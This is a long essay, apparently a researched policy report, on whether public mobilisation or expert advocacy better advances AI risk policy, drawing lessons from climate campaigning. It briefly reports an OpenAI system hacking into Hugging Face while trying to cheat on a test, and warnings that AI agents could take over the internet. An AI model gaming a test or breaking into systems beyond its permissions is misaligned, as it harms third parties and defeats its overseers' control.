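# Can public awareness move AI risk policy? Lessons from climate change advocacy

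## Climate politics and AI risk policy in brief

Climate campaigners have spent almost four decades trying to turn public knowledge of a danger into law. People who want stronger policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about whether to try the same, and both sides cite the climate movement as evidence. They worry about catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse (such as designing a biological weapon) or loss of human control. The rules they want would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Research on climate and AI advocacy comes mostly from the United States and Europe, and its findings may not hold elsewhere.

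### What each cause wants

Climate change became a public issue in the late 1980s. Since then, advocates have sought to cut greenhouse gas emissions through treaties (the UN climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015) and national measures such as carbon prices and subsidies for clean power. Their main goal was to hold warming well below 2°C, and they later added a stricter target of 1.5°C, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a longtime climate advocate. Some in the movement also want to end fossil fuel use completely and ban combustion-engine cars.

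The demands on AI are newer and less settled. Transparency rules would require developers to disclose how they build and test their models. Testing rules would let outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before its release. Liability would make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. A pause would stop work on more powerful systems until developers could show that those systems were safe. WeMove Europe's petition to the European Union, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), includes all four demands, but most advocates call for only some of them.

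They differ most over the pause. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

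Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work within the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and "pacing", a slower rate of improvement that gives safety work time to keep up. He adds, in a passage quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies that obey such a law should still be open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". "AI safety policy" can therefore mean anything from a disclosure form to a permanent ban, and a campaign that wins only disclosure may give supporters of a ban almost nothing they asked for.

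Little of this is federal law in the United States. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so that may change when they take over in January 2027.

### From awareness to outcome

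Arguments about public opinion often conflate four things. *Awareness* is knowing that a problem exists. Someone can know that the climate is warming without worrying about it or acting on it. *Concern* is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the problem. *Salience* is how much weight they give the issue relative to others, especially when they vote. The difference between concern and salience matters because a pollster's question prompts people to think about climate change, and they get no such prompt from a ballot paper. *Mobilisation* is turning concern into organised action, such as votes, calls to legislators, donations, protests or boycotts.

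Campaigners who rely on the public count on awareness leading to concern, concern to salience, salience to organised pressure, and pressure to law. The law must then lower emissions or make AI systems safer. This sequence can fail at any step. People may worry about a problem but still vote based on prices. They may organise but lose to opponents with more money. A legislature may pass a law that a later government repeals, or one too weak to change what companies do.

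Belief in climate change and concern about it were both high in the United States in the spring of 2026. Seven in ten Americans think global warming is happening, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a summary of a national survey by the science-education group NCSE. In Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), 44% of adults said they worried about it "a great deal", close to the record in a series that began in 1989, and another 22% worried "a fair amount".

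The link between public support and voting is weaker. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, asked registered voters about that year's congressional elections. 58% would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming, and 14% would prefer one who opposes it. Yet 59% said that a candidate's position on fossil fuels would not be a deciding factor in their vote. A quarter said they would vote only for someone who wanted to cut fossil-fuel use. That share was 57% among liberal Democrats and 27% among moderate and conservative Democrats. Many of these voters are therefore probably among the Democrats' safest supporters, whom the party's candidates least need to win over.

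Organised action is rarer still. In the same survey, 31% said they would contact government officials about global warming if someone asked them to, but only 10% had done so in the past year, and 2% were taking part in a campaign to persuade elected officials. These figures could not have been inferred from the level of concern alone. Small percentages may still matter, since a tenth of American registered voters is well over ten million people, and legislators may hear more from an active minority than from everyone else.

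Danielle Deiseroth, who used to run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, thinks climate groups make this mistake. In *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, Deiseroth (2026) argues that a candidate learns little from majority concern because voters rank the issue low, and that Democrats trying to win swing voters have stopped talking about climate for that reason. She was answering researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who concluded from the same widespread concern that politicians should keep climate on their agenda. Both sides agree that people are worried, but they disagree about how much that matters in an election.

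The chain is also only one route to an outcome. Deiseroth notes that the world economy is decarbonizing faster than expected, and she credits the falling cost of renewable energy and the clean-energy investments that followed the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate and spending law of 2022. Cheap solar panels cut emissions whether or not the buyer cares about the climate. A campaign can therefore fail while its cause advances, or get a law passed and receive credit for a change that would have happened anyway.

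### The inside game and the outside game

Advocates who doubt that public awareness will lead to policy change can try to skip most of the steps in between. The *inside game* seeks change through experts, officials, lobbying and jobs within companies. Its participants work close to the people who draft rules or decide how to test models, and they need to persuade perhaps a few hundred people. The *outside game* seeks change through public campaigns, protest and electoral pressure, and has to bring a very large number of people through every step.

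People worried about AI have mostly tried to influence policymakers directly rather than mobilise the public. Transformer's article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which included transparency rules; the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to evaluate models; and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It also calls these gains fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which no organised group of voters had demanded.

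The line between insider and public advocacy is not very firm. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction, has turned to book tours and protest speeches, as Transformer recounts in *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

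Several kinds of actor now compete to shape AI policy:

- **Protest groups**, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, hold demonstrations and ask for development to stop or slow.
- **Expert organisations** study the risks, draft policy and in some cases test models themselves, as the evaluation group METR does.
- **Companies** are the main target of any new rule, and they also lobby over its wording, publish proposals of their own and employ many of the leading safety researchers.
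- **Super PACs** are US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates; the best-funded one in this field, Leading the Future, backs candidates friendly to the industry, and the group Public First opposes it, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Older organisations with other main purposes have joined AI campaigns. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition behind Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called a walkout for October 2026, with two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, as partners.

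### Why people compare them

The harm in both cases crosses borders. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever a power station emits it, and a dangerous AI system could do damage far from the company that trained it. A country that restrains itself alone makes a sacrifice and is still exposed to harm from what other countries do. PauseAI wants individual countries to act immediately, but argues that only a global pause can last, because no state or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while rivals carry on.

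Experts also warned of both dangers before most people had felt any harm. Many of the AI warnings come from the industry itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of AI agents with similar faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt one of Amodei's proposals. It also reports that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings of this kind as hype for the companies' products.

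Climate and AI risk advocates both face wealthy industries, and both ask people to make sacrifices now for safety later. Climate policy may mean more expensive fuel or a lost job in a coal town, while AI policy may mean a medicine arrives some years late. Voters can't easily credit a politician for a disaster that didn't happen.

In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren points out another similarity, the fear of a point of no return. Climate scientists speak of tipping points, temperatures beyond which some changes become irreversible. AI researchers speak of a moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates out of control. She also suspects that both causes lack political will more than technical solutions. That is harder to accept for AI, because a government that wants to cut emissions can already buy wind turbines, while Amodei wants to slow down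 because researchers still need time to learn how to make powerful models behave as intended.

Even people who accept the comparison draw different lessons from it. The magazine Waging Nonviolence (2025) points to the decades of grassroots activism before Greta Thunberg's 2018 school strike and the millions of students who followed her. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also recommends patience, but would focus effort on organisations that can develop strategy and build relationships with people in power.

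The main positions on AI follow a similar split. Supporters of mass public pressure, including PauseAI and the research group Social Change Lab, argue that experts working quietly cannot match the industry's money, but that large numbers of organised citizens might. Supporters of expert advocacy and narrow coalitions argue that a popular movement would adopt misguided proposals and damage the credibility experts need to be heard. The policy writer Leicht makes this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Others think climate is a poor guide for either strategy because AI moves much faster, a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and those companies promise benefits, such as cures for major diseases, that nobody expected from coal.

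## The case for building mass public pressure

PauseAI began in 2023 as a chat server and now has national groups in more than fifteen countries. Da Rui and Fournes make its fullest argument for a mass movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic AI risk and believes most of it, but does nothing because her constituents never write to her about AI and her government is courting the industry for investment. Six months of letters from voters might persuade her to act, while a better briefing wouldn't.

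The case depends on four claims: companies and new governments can easily undo what insiders achieve, most people already favour caution, legislators act when they would lose votes by not acting, and only an organised public can match the influence of the industry's money.

### What insiders can lose

Quiet advocacy has had successes, and one of the best came under Rishi Sunak. Leicht, who opposes movement-building, recalls in *No more neutral experts* that Sunak met prominent safety advocates repeatedly as British prime minister. Sunak went on to found the UK's AI Security Institute and host the first AI Safety Summit. Leicht also thinks the approach advocates used in 2023 has stopped working.

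Supporters of a mass movement say insider advocacy stopped working because nobody outside the policy discussions had a stake in the results. They cite President Biden's AI order, which President Trump rescinded. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts how European lawmakers have delayed and cut back the main provisions of the AI Act.

Companies can back away too. Google DeepMind did not let the UK institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. In response, PauseAI's British chapter sent the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, an open letter signed by sixty policymakers. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes point out the timing, which fits their argument but doesn't prove that the letter caused the change.

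Critics answer that governments also repeal laws that mass movements fought for, so laws may be fragile because of elections rather than a lack of organized public support.

### Concern that nobody has organised

Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause on artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work) "is broadly popular with the US public". Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, similarly interprets the November elections as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72% of respondents in Britain said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

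Yet few people do anything about AI risk. The director of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls this a "mobilization gap" in the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab's report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement, mostly in rich countries, split between people fighting AI's current harms and people trying to prevent extinction.

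Da Rui and Fournes blame a lack of organisation rather than a lack of willing people. About two hundred people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, and in mid-2026 they were applying faster than the group could take them in. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians and senior professionals who worry about AI to fund managers. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps his clients, while one who loses money alone goes broke. Speaking out alone is similarly risky, so they keep quiet until enough respectable people have spoken. A visible movement would make it safer to speak, and each person who spoke would make it safer for others.

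They think advertising can't do this. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to train other volunteers, and hopes these volunteers will recruit people who already trust them.

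However, this caution may matter little to people when they vote. Social Change Lab conceded a related point in 2025, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*: "People are currently more infatuated with AI than fearful of it."

### Why votes would matter

Da Rui and Fournes write that the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's Brussels conference in February 2026, but asked for more public support. Bricmont had reason to be polite to her hosts, so this is weak evidence by itself. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer in Australia describes their first meeting with a politician's office, where a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI. Polls at the time showed that about four in five people were worried about its negative effects.

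Industry leaders' warnings haven't been enough either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act on them.

Da Rui and Fournes explain how a movement could change a legislator's mind by drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A clumsy letter still counts, because it shows that a voter cared enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI's own online tool somewhat weakens this argument, because it lets a supporter email a representative in under a minute. Such emails can show a movement's numbers but are weak evidence of its commitment.

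*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That count doesn't show how many groups campaigned without success, and "interest groups" covers far more than popular movements. Da Rui and Fournes admit that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have so much to gain from continuing to develop it.

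Sceptics reply that the most worried voters may, as with climate, be the ones whose support politicians can take for granted.

### Numbers against money

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Rogers and colleagues estimate that civic safety work receives less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Fundraising is unlikely to close a gap that large, so supporters of a movement look for a source of power other than money.

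Many advocates of mass public pressure remember SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and submit to outside audits. It was a moderate proposal of the kind insiders favour, but several leading companies opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. They conclude that making a proposal moderate doesn't secure the industry's consent.

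Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that can lend their own power. People who don't share the movement's focus on extinction agree. Amba Kak helps run the AI Now Institute, which long concentrated on government policy. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says policy efforts will fail "unless power is built from below".

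Leicht answers that a crowd large enough to frighten the industry would bring its own demands, which might not include the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post relays a harsher version, in which more skilled political operators take over the public anger that campaigners mobilize. His example is the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it to restrain the American railroads, but the railroads may have ended up using it against their competitors. AI companies might similarly gain control of a body that decides which research is safe, and use it to forbid everyone's research but their own.

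PauseAI has settled on a single demand, a pause under a binding international treaty, partly because a simple demand is hard to distort. National chapters sign a charter and use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. The organisation can use these rules to discipline a chapter, but they don't bind the millions of other people a successful campaign would mobilise.

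### How outsiders could help insiders

Few people in this camp want expert advocacy to stop. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US (which is separate from the international PauseAI), takes her model from animal welfare, where groups use different tactics. The Humane League asks food companies to pledge better conditions for animals and protests against those that refuse. More radical activists break into farms and film what they find, which gives companies that fear being filmed more reason to sign the pledge. The Good Food Institute can welcome the meat company Tyson's investment in alternatives to slaughter while the Humane League attacks Tyson in public.

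Elmore expects something similar in AI. An organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities depends on the developer for access, so it has to be careful not to offend it. If the public distrusted developers enough, developers would want the tester's approval and would depend on the tester instead. She also thinks that safety researchers who take jobs at AI companies confuse people, since it is not obvious why anyone would help build a dangerous technology in order to protect the world from it.

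Da Rui and Fournes use the activist Bill Moyer's four roles to describe the division of labour. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers brief politicians and draft policy. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and change agents organise everyone else. PauseAI considers itself a change agent. It holds protests to show how many people care and refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence. Confrontational groups can help or harm moderate ones, an influence researchers call the *radical flank effect*.

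### Lessons they take from climate

*I am Bing, and I am evil* (Hoel, 2023) argues bluntly that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote it in February 2023, after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had produced a run of hostile messages. He asks readers to imagine that they had understood climate change in 1970. They could have found many reasons why countries would never cooperate, and they would have been partly right, but Hoel argues that activism was still the correct response, even without a plan. He rules out violence, which he thinks always backfires.

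Hoel argues that even someone who would give humanity "solid Ds" on nuclear weapons and climate should settle for any passing grade, because the alternative is no future. That low standard is easier to accept for warming, which gets worse gradually, than for AI, where a single system escaping control might be catastrophic.

Another lesson is to distrust industry. Hoel compares making polite requests of AI companies to asking Exxon to stop drilling. De Simone, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that oil companies knowingly lied about fossil fuels, and that some safety advocates still mistakenly sort AI companies into good and bad. The comparison is imperfect because several AI executives have publicly warned about their own products, but de Simone thinks this changes little while they all stay in the race.

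Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, stresses the variety of tactics in climate advocacy. Climate groups have blocked roads, bought shares in energy companies to challenge the management, and helped green candidates win office. They quarrel constantly, but she thinks their shared aim of slowing and reversing warming makes them a movement. AI campaigners don't have a shared aim yet. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence want different things, and Rogers isn't sure they could agree on one goal.

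There are signs that "slow down" might work as a shared demand. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that it united an otherwise mixed crowd at a London march in February 2026. In October, a nurses' union and the Women's March also partnered with Irreplaceable on a walkout calling for a "freeze". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters that day also wanted more thoughtful regulation from Congress, a much milder demand than a freeze.

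Climate campaigners gained support by linking a distant danger to things people could see, such as traffic fumes. Social Change Lab wants AI campaigners to do the same with wrongful arrests and lost jobs. PauseAI has tried this with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", and its French chapter used the theme to recruit six partner organisations and hold demonstrations in three cities at once. The choice of harm may matter, since AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, according to the Contentious Politics of AI network's *Monthly contestation updates*. This approach has a drawback, however. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates, in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

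*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, summarises the philosopher Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis that destabilises the system, a disruptive movement that challenges those in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and Europe's heatwaves in 2026 did not lead to change on the scale of the climate problem. The essay argues that AI governance has plenty of ideas and could easily have a crisis, but lacks a movement. Da Rui and Fournes agree that campaigners must organise before a crisis, because the opening it creates will be brief.

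The examples don't fit the theory as well as they seem to. The floods and heatwaves came after the school strikes of 2018 and 2019, when the climate movement was already large and detailed proposals existed. Krznaric's conditions may be necessary, but these cases suggest they are not sufficient. The cases are also in some tension with Hoel's advice that plans can come later.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the older precedent of the British abolitionists. He told Transformer that they attacked a trade "deeply embedded in the economy" and won by combining popular support with a campaign aimed at lawmakers. They formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Ending slavery itself took about three more decades. Miller's example gives reason to hope that a public campaign can beat an entrenched industry, but the abolitionists needed far longer than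 the two or three years in which PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass.

### What the position predicts

If the four claims are right, campaigns should make more people aware of AI risk and also make it matter more to how they vote. Among legislatures whose voters are equally worried, those that face an organised constituency should pass stronger laws, and those laws should more often survive a change of government. Industry spending should have less influence on elections where opponents have organised. Climate policy should have advanced faster after the school strikes, in ways that cheap solar panels can't explain. Repeated defeats for well-organised campaigns, or repeated cases of lasting laws passed without public pressure, would be strong evidence against the case.

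The theory also implies that a shock will fade from the news unless a movement is ready to use it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is consistent with this so far, since no federal law has followed. But people who think movements are irrelevant would also have expected Congress to do nothing, so the incident doesn't help decide between the two views.

PauseAI's growth is easier to measure. A handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023, and 300 came to the London march of February 2026. A London march in November drew hundreds, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The danger of human extinction"), or about 1,000, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Turnout has grown quickly from a tiny base but is still far below the millions who joined the school strikes. Fournes puts the chance of building a large,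 effective movement in under two years at more than 80%, provided that PauseAI gets ten times its present resources. He gives no figure for the chance that governments would then agree to a pause.

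## The case for expert advocacy and narrow coalitions

Opponents of a mass movement on AI risk make two arguments. The first is that officials and organised interests settle most technical policy while voters pay attention to other things, so advocates should invest in lasting organisations, businesses that gain from regulation, and relationships with policymakers. The second is that a mass movement would do harm. Someone can accept one without the other. Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts essay on climate lessons, accepts most of the first but also wants broad public support.

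### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, argues that business usually wins *quiet politics*, or policymaking that attracts little public attention. The book compares the rules on hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against its managers' wishes) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures mostly stay out and managers write the rules. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, rather than to campaign donations. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that one Dutch committee looked like a failure, but corporate leaders had used it to shape the agenda and keep their freedom of action. Business loses much of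 this advantage when a dull subject suddenly matters to voters, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest once did.

Culpepper's theory is a problem for AI safety advocates who prefer to work with officials privately. AI companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so officials have good reason to defer to the companies. If Culpepper is right, keeping AI policy out of public view should help the companies, and his theory supports PauseAI more than it supports PauseAI's critics.

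Culpepper now puts more hope in public anger. He compares scandals to earthquakes that release pressure built up over years, according to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*. But he thinks a scandal leads to reform only when someone has a policy ready, people have a convincing story about who is to blame, and politicians can turn outrage into lasting rules. Expert organisations can prepare the policy, but they probably can't generate the outrage.

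Quiet politics suits supporters of regulation only if they are a strong organised interest themselves. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that they are. He rejects the comparison with small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because AI policy groups have money, good ideas and connections in Washington. The industry is also divided. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI rules. That makes the contest more even, but a lobby that depends on one developer's money may be reluctant to ask for rules that developer dislikes.

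### How climate policy built its own supporters

Jacob Edenhofer and other political scientists have applied the theory to early climate policy, which dealt largely with power stations. Rules for power stations apply directly to only a few companies. Households may pay slightly more for electricity, but their lights work as before, so officials can negotiate with utilities without most voters noticing. Voters are more likely to notice policies on cars and home heating. Car owners are more likely to oppose carbon taxes, as are rural residents with few other ways to travel, according to Schwander and Fischer's review of research on rich democracies, *From a cultural to a distributive issue*.

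Clean-energy policy also created a lobby for more of it, a process the legal scholar Eric Biber describes in Legal Planet's *Quiet Climate Policy*. Governments paid for research, gave tax credits and required utilities to buy renewable power. Manufacturers learned by building more, and prices fell. The companies that grew then had a reason to defend the policies. When Congress repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy support in 2025, these companies lost heavily, but Biber thinks the repeal would have been much harsher without them. He also credits them with helping to prevent punitive taxes and regulations on renewables in conservative Texas.

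Biber's claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe the harsher repeal he has in mind. It is also unclear how much electoral power the industry has. Renewable energy employed 12.7 million people worldwide in 2021, but Schwander and Fischer say researchers have largely neglected how such jobs affect people's political views.

AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the solar industry. A buyer may choose a solar panel because it is cheap, but Newman doubts that safe AI will ever have an economic advantage over unsafe AI. The closest candidate is probably independent testing. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht wants governments to help create a closely supervised market for outside assessors, who would have a financial interest in keeping testing laws. But they would be a small industry, and assessors paid by developers might hesitate to push for stricter laws.

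### Newman's long game

In 2023, when many people had just discovered AI risk and were close to panic, Newman reminded them that solar panels had cost about 400 times as much in 1975. Climate advocates in the 1970s could not have drafted today's policies, but they could start building the organisations that later would. In his example, the Inflation Reduction Act, decades of public advocacy made Congress willing to spend on a huge scale, and groups that had worked for years on policy and relationships with legislators supplied many of the well-designed details.

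Newman recommends the same patience for AI, along with some early victories, even small ones. Once engineers have a reliable way to watermark AI-generated content, for instance, a government could require watermarks. He also wants a broad coalition, in which people worried about spam or job losses count as allies of people worried about extinction. His advice supports building institutions but not keeping the coalition narrow.

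Newman assumed there would be time for a long-term strategy because he expected AI's disruptions over the next few years to resemble problems society already knew how to handle, with the most serious risks coming later. Amodei's warning that AI could take over the internet within a year suggests there may be much less time, which is also a reason to value organisations that started early.

### Why a movement might ask for the wrong things

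Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published his case against building a movement in September 2025. He first argues that useful policy requests keep changing as researchers learn more, Chinese models improve and developers find new ways to make models more capable. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, as PauseAI proposed in 2024, would have had an unworkable demand within about a year. Experts can drop a request that no longer makes sense, but people who joined a movement because of it may feel betrayed. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united very different people behind one goal, and Leicht doubts that anyone could easily have redirected them to another. The modest rules that experts favoured in 2025, such as protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to rally a crowd.

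This assumes that a movement has to specify the policy details itself. Climate campaigners could demand lower emissions and leave others to choose between taxes and subsidies, and a demand to "slow down" AI might work the same way. Leicht expects legislators to exploit such vagueness by passing laws that look tough but do little for safety. His British example is also weaker than it looks, because many of the same voters later rallied behind Nigel Farage again, this time over immigration.

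Campaigners could correct a bad law if they could see it failing. Road-safety groups can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Leicht argues that there is no such number for AI risk, and that some apparent victories make matters worse. A company that keeps a powerful model for internal use looks cautious, but the model could still be stolen or escape control. In the August 2026 ChinaTalk interview *how ai becomes a political crisis*, he cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control over a model used internally, which rules on public releases would not have prevented.

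That incident also shows that some failures are visible. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered work on a system for reporting AI incidents. Campaigners may eventually be able to track the number of reported incidents, though a rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous or only that companies have become more honest.

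Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and they would outnumber people worried about extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. He said the two sides struggle to agree on data centres' water use, for example.

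Six months after Leicht's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety concerns as "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind such ideas, and notes that the bill never defined "safe". Leicht thinks a diluted version of a good idea is more dangerous in AI than in climate, where almost any measure that cuts emissions helps a little. A pause in the United States alone might move AI development to countries with weaker safeguards, so he thinks its success depends on an enforceable treaty. The treaty is also the hardest part to achieve, and politicians who want a victory before the next election would be tempted to postpone it.

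A pause advocate's reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, points out that the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The advocate expects national security officials to resist a pause that binds only the United States, and thinks safety advocates should steer an anti-AI movement that is happening anyway. Leicht agrees in his response that the movement will happen, but thinks safety advocates have enough influence to damage their own reputation by joining it and too little to secure a treaty. The pause advocate finds it hard to imagine that their influence falls between those two levels.

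Evidence since then is mixed. Sanders's later bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence addresses safety advocates' main concern much more directly than a halt to construction would. But in November, by Gage's count, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes can block a data centre in Ohio, but developers can train the same model elsewhere.

### Why a movement might damage existing support

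Many Americans already favour AI regulation, and Leicht thinks their support influences legislators because it looks genuine. He credits it with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A senator who receives 5,000 calls cares less about the callers than about the many other voters who may agree with them. If the senator learns that a donor paid organisers to produce the calls, the calls become much weaker evidence of what other voters think. Opponents can then accuse the campaign of *astroturfing*, or passing off a funded effort as spontaneous, and can dismiss unprompted calls as well. Leicht says Trump administration officials were already watching who funded safety groups.

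Leicht may overestimate how much legislators care where support comes from. Safety and populist super PACs spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage, much of it openly from people and companies in the AI industry. The Democrats backed by Public First's network won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. This is only a partial test, because a Democratic wave could explain both results and super PACs don't claim to be volunteer groups. Leicht's preferred groups also need donors, and opponents could accuse them of the same thing.

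The remaining danger is guilt by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so a protest may be the first they hear of it. Leicht recalls how the field was damaged by its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. He accepts that confrontational groups can benefit moderate ones, but only when people can tell the two apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

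Opponents could use recent incidents against a public movement. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist reportedly linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In 2026, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note on his doorstep opposing data centres, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). Avoiding a movement may not prevent such acts. Transformer argues that safety advocates, by working behind the scenes, left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling.

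Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks many technical and policy experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She told Transformer that some are "very rude and dismissive, frankly, about public involvement", though she has more sympathy for those who fear AI will divide the parties. Her reply weakens Leicht's claim that a movement can handle only very simple ideas, but it doesn't address his worry about capture, because a trade union whose members understood AI perfectly would still put jobs first when bargaining over a bill.

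### Narrow groups and quiet bargains

Leicht wants organisations that each speak for a particular group, instead of a movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. A group with a narrow purpose is harder to take over, and its mistakes don't discredit safety researchers, because few people would think of it as a safety group.

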